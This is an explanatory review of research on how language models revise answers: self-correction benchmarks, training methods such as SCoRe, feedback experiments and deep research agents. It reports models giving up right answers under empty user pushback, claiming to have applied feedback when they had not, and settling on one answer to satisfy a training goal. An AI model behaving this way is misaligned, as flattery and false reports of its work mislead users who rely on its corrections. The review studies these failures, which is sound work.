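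There is little direct evidence for Li's similar explanation, that the stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper". When Li had each model classify its own errors, arithmetic slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's and 22 percent of DeepSeek's. But they made up only 37 percent of Claude's, and Claude had the highest correction rate when asked to revise. A better test would give all three models the same wrong solutions. Li also didn't ask the models to revise correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether revision would have helped overall.

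### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* covers newer models and a wider range of tasks. Self-correction succeeded most clearly on SAT problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every part of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Self-correction helped least on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, where a model that doesn't know the answer has little to check its choice against.

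The table gives accuracy before and after revision. The "broken" columns give the share of initially right answers that became wrong, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | SAT | SAT broken | Expert questions | Expert broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 10% → 13% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 11% → 14% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 1% | 14% → 20% | 63% |
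| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 1% | 17% → 24% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 27% |

(The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

Accuracy rose on both the SAT and the expert questions, but for different reasons. On the SAT, the models fixed many wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. On the expert questions, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. They still gained a few points because, as in the two-state model, they started with so few right answers to lose. On these questions, the models seem to have been drawing new answers more than checking their old ones.

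The study has no baseline in which the models answer again from scratch. On the SAT puzzles, though, the low break rates suggest that the models were checking their answers, because fresh attempts would probably fail on some puzzles that the first attempt had solved. The results on the expert questions show no such sign of checking.

Other results fit the same pattern. The study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate how easy it was to check answers in each part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (correlation 0.54). Both ratings come from models, so they are only rough guides.

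In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. Many clues are reasonable, so the model can't check one as it can check a SAT solution. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Two other models improved significantly, so replacing nearly every clue was specific to this model.

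### The same error in someone else's words

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it has the knowledge to correct. Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to isolate this case. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it. One model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user's message gave the answer as 3, but when its own reply began with the same error, it stopped without correcting it.

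The test had three sets of questions: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with real errors from other models' solutions. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as follows:

**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when errors are in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 percent of the errors in a user's message but only 20 percent of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average of 64.5 percent for 14 models is therefore not the share of all errors that they left uncorrected. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, also had blind spots, of 52.5 percent and 41.4 percent respectively.

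This gap can't come from missing knowledge, because the question and the error are identical in both conditions. Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, across the two conditions and found a pattern that distinguishes the user's words from the model's own. Shifting the activity toward the user end of this pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

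The result is much weaker for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Pasting a draft into a new conversation as someone else's work might expose a few more mistakes, but most would remain. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how often a model misses errors it could have caught, and says 64.5 percent isn't an estimate of failure in ordinary use.

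Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training examples. The examples used to train ordinary chatbots are mostly polished answers, and a typical one contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". Examples written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, typically contain between 30 and 170 such words. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these examples, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. The model improved on mathematics even though nearly all the examples covered other subjects, so it seems to have learned a habit rather than facts.

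### Second thoughts inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models often question their own work before answering, and Tsui's experiments suggest that this can change the outcome. These models had little or no blind spot, and some did better when the error was in their own text. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, reached the right answer in 56.7 percent of cases with a planted error. Adding "Wait" after the error raised this to 90.2 percent, almost the same as the 90.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. For Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, the figures were 11.7 percent with it off, 86.8 percent with "Wait" added and 84.3 percent with reasoning on.

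Training on reasoning examples didn't always remove the problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions. These tests also don't measure either the break rate or how often a model, when it reconsiders, keeps a wrong answer that it reached by itself.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found that reasoning models showed no advantage. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write four new questions each for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to work in this way, be clear and not too complicated, and not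 copy an existing test.

Three language models judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that had written it had to explain why, write advice for itself and try again with that advice. The model had some help, since the judges had already identified the bad questions. Even so, the share of valid questions rose only from 23 to 44 percent.

Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4 percent had the same type of fault as the first. Chance alone would have produced 74.7 percent, because a few types of fault were so common. The excess of 10.7 points is statistically clear, but it is much weaker evidence of a failure to learn from the critique than the 85.4 percent suggests on its own. That percentage also excludes second attempts that succeeded.

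In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day. It reasoned that the riddle, though widely shared, wasn't part of the test, but it is one of the test's standard questions. On its second attempt, it justified the choice and submitted the riddle again. It had recited the rule against copying but applied it incorrectly.

In one condition, Weatherhead and colleagues had the model replace the failed questions without writing any advice. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-advice. Writing an explanation of the failure worked best, by roughly one extra valid question, but the benefit wasn't significant for six of the eight models individually. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from trying again. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

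### Why imitation wasn't enough

The simplest way to teach revision is to train a model to imitate many examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash and competition mathematics problems. Before training, the model got 52.6 percent of the problems right at first and 41.4 percent after reviewing its work. In its review, it corrected 4.6 percent of all answers and changed 15.8 percent from right to wrong.

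One version trained the model only on its own successful corrections. Its accuracy still fell from 55.4 to 41.2 percent when it reviewed its answers. Every training example began with a mistake, so the model got no practice in leaving right answers alone. After examples in which both the first and second answers were right were added, accuracy rose on review, but by only 0.4 points. A second version paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. Accuracy then rose by 1.8 points on review, mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. When right-to-right examples were added to this version, the model stopped correcting its answers altogether, and accuracy was 55.0 percent before and after review.

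Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons for these results. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can satisfy the training goal by giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it with little or no change. The trained models did this in many cases, often making no edits at all.

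### How SCoRe works

Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program compares its answers with the answer key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model practices on its own current mistakes, which deals with the first problem. The training has two stages to deal with the second:

1. The model earns rewards for right second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed just by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
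2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for improving from the first to the second. The bonus makes it less attractive to settle on one answer and repeat it.

The answer key is available only during training. At test time, the model receives a message saying that there might be an error and must decide whether there is one.

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on mathematics problems by 15.6 points. When revising without help, the untrained model lost 11.2 points between its first and second answers, while the trained model gained 4.4. The trained model still left most of its wrong answers uncorrected. On programming problems, the corresponding improvement over the untrained model was 9.1 points.

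### Later training methods

Most of the later methods also use reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits it, rather than fine-tuning on examples, with making self-correction usable. Tsui succeeded with 5,306 examples, but measured recovery from planted errors. Kumar and colleagues used a harder test, which counted the model's own errors and the correct answers it made wrong.

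Some researchers have changed what the model practices on. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts by training the model to correct individual reasoning steps, and reports more robust results than when training starts with fine-tuning or no preparation. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses two stages to train models that write code to reproduce a chart. The model first learns by revising the same draft in many different ways, then trains on drafting and revising together. Its first drafts also improved.

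*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses training in revision to improve a model's first answers. The models it started with were good at writing answers but poor at revising them. It first trains a model to revise, which also tends to make responses extremely long because the model keeps correcting itself. It then trains the model to include those improvements in its first answer. If this works, users will have fewer errors to flag, but the errors that remain may be harder to fix.

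Training a model to give better answers doesn't necessarily make it better at judging when to change them. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe and then had other models dispute their answers. The SCoRe versions gave better first answers than the original models but abandoned correct ones under challenge at a similar rate. The original models mostly yielded whether or not the challenger was right. Qwen ended with the right answer 53.3 percent of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and 84.1 percent when it was wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma, the figures were 25.1 and 93.2 percent.

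During training in Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer whether or not the answer is right, judges the argument and then gives a final answer. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgments, and it penalizes abandoning a right answer as heavily as rejecting a valid correction. The arguing step earns no reward, so the model has no incentive to make its objections easy to dismiss.

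When tested against eleven leading models, the versions trained this way gave up correct answers less often than the conventionally trained ones, by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, with no loss of accuracy in their first answers. Removing the content of the arguments, along with the training that depended on it, eliminated between half and two-thirds of the gain.

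## Experiments in which the model is told its answer is wrong

If experimenters tell a model which of its answers are wrong and it still doesn't fix them, the reason can't be that it failed to notice the errors.

Tao and colleagues ran one of the simplest tests of this kind. They first collected revisions that people and models made with no errors flagged, which give a baseline for judging the effect of flagging.

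### People and models revising under the same rules

In the first pass, each person or model answered a question. In the second, they saw the question again with an earlier answer, which was their own, another person's or another model's. They had to say whether they agreed or disagreed with it and then give their own answer. They received no other information.

Tao and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks and hired 10 to 15 non-expert annotators for each task. The first task was to read a film review and guess the rating from 1 to 10 that its writer had given. The second was to read a mathematics question with one answer selected, which could be right or wrong, and identify which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer. The third was to answer questions about the order of events.

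People improved on all three tasks. On the reasoning task, their average accuracy rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.9 to 81.5 percent. On the film ratings, people's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rating) fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models got worse on this task, and Claude's error grew from 1.59 to 2.06.

The film ratings exaggerate the contrast between people and models. People started with larger errors than any of the models, so they had more room to improve. The instruction to agree or disagree may also have encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and their accuracy still fell, but by less. The reasoning task is a better comparison because people and Claude were equally accurate at the start, but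 people may have improved through practice between the two passes.

The models showed some ability to spot their errors. On the reasoning task, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Accuracy barely changed, because some revisions replaced one wrong answer with another and others replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Tao and colleagues also ran the reasoning task on two newer models without flagging errors. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2's from 84.2 to 83.1. The first drop is about as large as the normal variation between runs. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, found larger differences between models on a second pass. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many wrong answers and kept all its right ones, while GPT-5.4 without extended thinking changed 30 percent of its right answers to wrong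 ones and gained only 2.9 points overall. The published percentages suggest a sample of about 35 observations per model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### A flag with no explanation

Tao and colleagues then added an oracle to the reasoning task. If the model's first answer was wrong, it received the message "Your previous answer is incorrect" and a request to reconsider, but not the right answer. If its first answer was right, it received confirmation and the option to keep or reconsider that answer.

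The table shows the results, averaged over ten runs. The number of wrong first answers comes from each model's accuracy on the 709 questions.

| Model | Wrong first answers | Flagged answers corrected | Accuracy gain over revision without flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | about 177 | 17.1% | 3.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 159 | 16.8% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-4o | about 141 | 33.4% | 7.4 points |
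| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 121 | 37.2% | 6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 37 | 41.3% | 1.1 points |

The feedback helped every model, but most answers flagged as wrong were still wrong after revision. Part of the gain came from the models keeping between 97 and 99.9 percent of their right answers. That figure doesn't show how often they would keep a right answer that was flagged as wrong, because the oracle had marked these answers as right.

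### Whether guessing is a fair comparison

Each question had four options, so a model guessing among the three left after its first answer was flagged as wrong would be right a third of the time. Mistral and Llama were right only half that often, and GPT-4o matched the guessing rate. Claude beat that rate by about five questions and DeepSeek-R1 by about three, which could be luck.

Guessing is a fair baseline for someone building a system, because a few lines of code can pick one of the three remaining options at random. If the model does worse than that, there is no benefit in asking it to reconsider.

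Guessing is a harsh standard for judging whether a model can use a flag sensibly, because the flagged questions are the ones the model got wrong, often because it gave the right option a low probability. Suppose a model gives option A a 50 percent chance of being right, B 30 percent, and C and D 10 percent each, and the right answer is C. Learning that A is wrong raises B to 60 percent and C to only 20. If the model then picks options in proportion to these chances, it will be right 20 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three remaining options. If it always picks the most likely option, it will be wrong every time. In both cases the model has used the flag correctly, but does worse than guessing because its initial probabilities were poor.

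A model can also score below a third by repeating the rejected answer, which makes no sense if it accepts the flag. The correction rate doesn't distinguish this from switching to another wrong option. Deleting the rejected option and asking the question afresh could separate the two. If the model still did badly, it probably lacked the knowledge to answer. If it did much better, its earlier answer had probably lowered its score.

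### Ten rounds with a helper that knows the answer

A bare "incorrect" leaves the model to work out what went wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave models much more help. Whenever a model's answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Each new prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. There were three grades of feedback:

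1. The message "The answer is wrong!"
2. An explanation of the error that the same model wrote after seeing the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution.
3. An explanation that a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote from the same information.

The explanations could describe the faulty step but not reveal the final answer. If the answer appeared, the researchers masked it. In the paper's example, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23, then 2 more. The model correctly calculates that 35 remain after the first loss but then subtracts 2 from 58. The feedback was that it should subtract 2 from 35.

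The models were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), science questions (GPQA), two broad sets of exam questions (MMLU and MMLU Pro), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. The researchers left correct answers alone, so accuracy could not fall and the experiment does not measure the break rate.

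With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME and 96.5 percent on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which progress slowed sharply.

Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The ceiling can be below 100 percent because some feedback was faulty. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. On the other multiplication task, which applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary-looking numbers, no model exceeded 20 percent.

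The GPQA result is surprising because the questions normally have four options. A model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science. When told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick still missed about 14 percent of the questions after ten rounds, so it must have repeated rejected options unless some of its answers were unreadable. Jiang and colleagues saw this repetition directly on other multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to the same one or two choices.

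### Why the errors persisted

To find out why some questions remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify each failure. "Feedback resistance" meant the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't apply it properly. "Poor feedback" meant the feedback was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant. Two people checked samples of the classifications and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time.

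| Task | Model | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

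Resistance accounted for most failures on every task, but some of these percentages are based on very few questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the Claude models eventually solved most of them. The 85.7 percent on GPQA could be six questions out of seven.

The word "resistance" may also suggest more stubbornness than the classification can establish. The same category can include a model that ignores the feedback and repeats the same answer ten times, and a model that redoes a long calculation as instructed but makes a mistake at a new step. The second model has followed the feedback but lacks the skill to complete the calculation correctly.

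A further experiment suggests that models fail partly because they repeat earlier wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers in each round, threw out any answer that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and other questions, though it stayed below the ceiling. Making the models' word choices more random did little alone.

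Jiang and colleagues also found that confident models benefited least from feedback. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same prompt and seeing how much the answers differed. Feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers when nearly all the samples agreed, and 40 to 80 percent when the samples varied most. However, they took these samples after the model had read the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times at that point is already failing to use the feedback, so the agreement may partly measure resistance to feedback rather than cause it.

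Other explanations had less support. Resistance had little connection with how many steps a problem needed or how well known its subject was, and different models got stuck on different questions. The models' own accounts didn't explain it either. In more than 95 percent of cases they said they understood the feedback, and in more than 96 percent they said they would update their beliefs. A chatbot's statement that "You're right, I've corrected that" is therefore poor evidence that it has corrected the error.

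### Pointing to the error

A user can also flag a particular step or word. Tyen and colleagues tested how much this helps, using step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The problems involved sorting words, tracking objects that change places, logical deduction, arithmetic and matching brackets. For most of them, human annotators marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best model tested, found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there wasn't one, only 52.9 percent of the time.

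Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error. Their software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had the model rewrite that step, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. The model then completed the solution. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
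|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the first mistake fixed about 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random location. The shares of right answers broken are out of all right answers, including those whose solutions contained no mistake. With the true location, the software did not change those solutions, so it could break only right answers that PaLM 2 had reached despite a mistake. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. This undercuts, at least for PaLM 2, the title's claim that models can correct errors once they know the location, although the procedure allowed only one new solution per problem.

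In simulations, revision fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it broke of the right ones on most tasks once 60 to 70 percent of the error locations given to the model were correct. The effect on overall accuracy also depends on how many answers were right before revision. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task, even with perfect locations, revision would raise a starting accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower a starting accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

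Newer models need less help finding the mistaken step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested reasoning models on the same collection of mistakes and concluded that these models had begun to identify and reason about errors that ordinary models had missed.

In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked the wrong words in German translations of software documentation. Llama 13B, which had produced the translations, then corrected them with or without the marks, using five similar corrections as examples.

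Llama changed 7.3 percent of the wrong words without marks and 14.8 percent with them, so it left about 85 percent of the marked words alone. The marks also doubled its changes to unmarked words, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent, which suggests that it edited more everywhere rather than only where the translators had marked errors. The marks did improve its edits to the wrong words. Among 100 sentences chosen for having the most such edits, three of the researchers judged 67 percent correct with marks and 32 percent without.

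The marks barely helped GPT-3.5 find the errors in the same translations. It changed 76.7 percent of the wrong words without them and 78.4 percent with them. The marks slightly reduced its changes to unmarked words, from 15.9 to 13.9 percent. Berger and colleagues didn't manually check whether its edits were correct.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent model, by planting errors in responses and simulating short replies from a user. The model's new responses dealt with the error 81.7 percent of the time with no feedback, 84.9 percent after a reply such as "Nope", and 90.9 percent after a reply that indicated what was wrong without giving the answer. Compared with no feedback, indicating the problem halved the number of errors that remained. Replies such as "Nope" helped little overall, and in one of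 the four groups of responses the model did worse with them than with no feedback.

### False claims built on the first error

Correcting the flagged words may not be enough if later text depends on them. Suppose a passage says that the Suez Canal opened in 1871, "the year after the Franco-Prussian War began". The war began in 1870, so correcting the year to 1869 makes the rest of the sentence false.

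In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested what happens when the model rewrites everything after the first error. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B, and kept 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. ALLaM-2-7B supplied 72 of them. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and had the model continue from there. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, then counted the false or unsupported claims that followed.

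Inserting the correct fact in place of the model's first mistake reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. The average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75, and the text was about as long as before.

Replacing a wrong fact with a different wrong one was about as effective at avoiding later errors as replacing it with the correct one. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both kinds of replacement, 54.6 percent had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8 percent had none after another wrong one. The difference could easily be chance. The models could also seldom produce the correct fact themselves, answering only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again in isolation.

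Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break a chain of claims that depended on the original error, or that some of the later errors were unrelated inventions that happened not to recur. The second explanation is quite plausible because they kept only answers that had gone on to build on an error, so almost any fresh continuation would probably look better. The results might also differ for facts that the models know.

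### Giving up right answers

A user who says "that's wrong" may be mistaken. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, respond to challenges that contain no evidence. In each of 67,640 conversations across seven tasks, a model answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers, was challenged, and then kept or changed its answer. The models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

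The wording made a large difference:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
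| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the changes weren't random. Accuracy still fell because, as in the two-state model, the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 initially got 88.4 percent right. It changed 10.4 percent of those answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It also changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers, but that could have raised its accuracy by at most 3.5 points, even if every new answer had been right.

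Later experiments challenged both right and wrong answers, and measured how often models abandoned the right ones and fixed the wrong ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model told that its answer was wrong abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers and fixed about 6 percent of its wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a Qwen and a Llama model. Under pushback, they gave up about 42 percent of their right answers but corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of their wrong ones.

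These figures give the two rates needed to calculate the net gain per flag. Roughly four out of five flags would have to be right to avoid lowering the chemistry model's accuracy, and about three out of four for the two small models.

A model can be easy to talk out of right answers and still rarely fix wrong ones, because fixing an answer requires finding the right replacement as well as abandoning the original. As an invented example, suppose a model abandons 42 percent of its answers when challenged, whether they are right or wrong, and finds the right replacement for a third of the wrong ones it abandons. It will lose 42 percent of its right answers and fix 14 percent of its wrong ones.

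### Challenges to newer models

Two papers from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about whether an empty challenge can help. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, found that such challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, but that neither challenging the model nor asking again corrected wrong answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge could lead the model to correct its errors if it could reason before answering. Both results could hold if the papers tested different kinds of error, because extra reasoning can uncover a slip but can't supply a missing fact.

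More capable models aren't necessarily less likely to abandon right answers when challenged. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 20 percent of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned none. The paper attributes this difference to GPT-5.2's greater capability, but each figure comes from only 20 answers, so GPT-5.2 changed just four. By contrast, in Laban and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 54.9 percent of its right answers across the five challenges. The questions and wording evidently matter at least as much as the model.

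There is less evidence on the models of late 2026, and it is less direct. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. It assessed replies as a whole in multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't show how often models abandoned right answers. The models were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). A prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them significantly more likely to respond in a cold or paternalistic way.

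*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. It warns that suppressing the first behavior can weaken the second. A model trained only to change its answers less often could therefore look more reliable in tests that flag correct answers as wrong, while ignoring more flags on actual errors.

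## Revising long reports after feedback

In most of the experiments so far, a model revised a short answer or a single solution. A long report can contain a hundred claims, so a revision that corrects the flagged one may still damage many others. Chen and colleagues measured both effects in deep research agents, programs in which a language model searches the web and writes a long report with citations.

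The study tested five agents: OpenAI's (on o4-mini), Perplexity's Sonar, LangChain's Open Deep Research (mainly on GPT-4.1-mini), Tongyi and DR Tulu. The 266 questions came from three existing test sets. Each question had a list of points that a good report should cover, averaging 13 to 26 points depending on the test set. GPT-4.1-mini scored each point 1 if the report covered it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all.

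### Simulated feedback

After writing a first report, each agent received one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Content feedback.** The researchers picked a point that the report hadn't fully covered, and a language model turned it into a casual request. One request praised a report's account of a gene pathway in liver cancer and asked for other pathways too.
- **Format feedback.** This was a request to change the presentation but not the content, for example by adding a glossary.
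- **Self-reflection.** The whole message was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

Two of the researchers checked 100 simulated requests, 50 about content and 50 about format. They judged all of them natural and at least 90 percent of each kind specific to the draft. None of the format requests required a change to the content. Real users can be vaguer or contradict themselves, so the simulated requests were probably easier to follow than real ones.

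Chen and colleagues measured the damage with their break rate, the share of covered points that score lower after revision. For content feedback, they also calculated how often the agent did what the user asked:

**incorporation rate = requested points fully covered after revision ÷ all requested points**

For format feedback, a language model compared the two versions and decided whether the agent had made the change.

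### Requests met and points lost

The agents made over 90 percent of the requested changes, but they also damaged much of what they had already written.

| Agent | Content requests met | Broken after content feedback | Broken after format feedback | Broken after self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
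| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The average break rate was about 31 percent after content feedback and 21 percent after format feedback. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the breaks and agreed with about 96 percent of the automatic judge's scores, so most of the breaks were probably real.

In one case, a user asked an agent to vary the sentence length in an article about Palantir. The new version dropped a paragraph about how the company went public and kept only one sentence on the subject.

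Overall coverage usually fell after content feedback, by up to 11.5 percentage points, because each request concerned one point while many others were at risk. For example, if the first report fully covers ten of 15 equally important points, an agent that meets one request 92 percent of the time gains 0.92 points on average. If it breaks 31 percent of the ten covered points, it loses 1.55 points when they drop to partial coverage, or 3.1 when they disappear. Coverage then falls by 4 to 15 percentage points, unless the agent also adds other missing points. DR Tulu, which had the lowest break rate after content feedback, was the only agent to gain coverage on any of the three test sets.

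Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests caused more damage than self-reflection because they led to more aggressive edits. But break rates fell when a message contained several requests instead of one, which that explanation doesn't easily account for. An agent given a single request may reshape the whole report around that topic, though the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the reason, a user with several corrections would probably do better to send them together.

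### Citations

Citation accuracy, the share of cited claims that the cited page supports, fell after content feedback for all four agents that gave citations. (Tongyi's developers hadn't trained it to cite sources.) The falls ranged from 4.0 to 26.7 points across agents and test sets. This table gives the average number of cited claims per report before and after the revision, calculated from the published counts:

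| Agent | Supported by the source | Not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.6 → 11.4 | 8.7 → 11.6 |
| Sonar | 96.4 → 67.0 | 29.4 → 51.1 |
| LangChain | 27.3 → 21.2 | 8.4 → 9.0 |
| DR Tulu | 43.0 → 42.4 | 19.9 → 23.4 |

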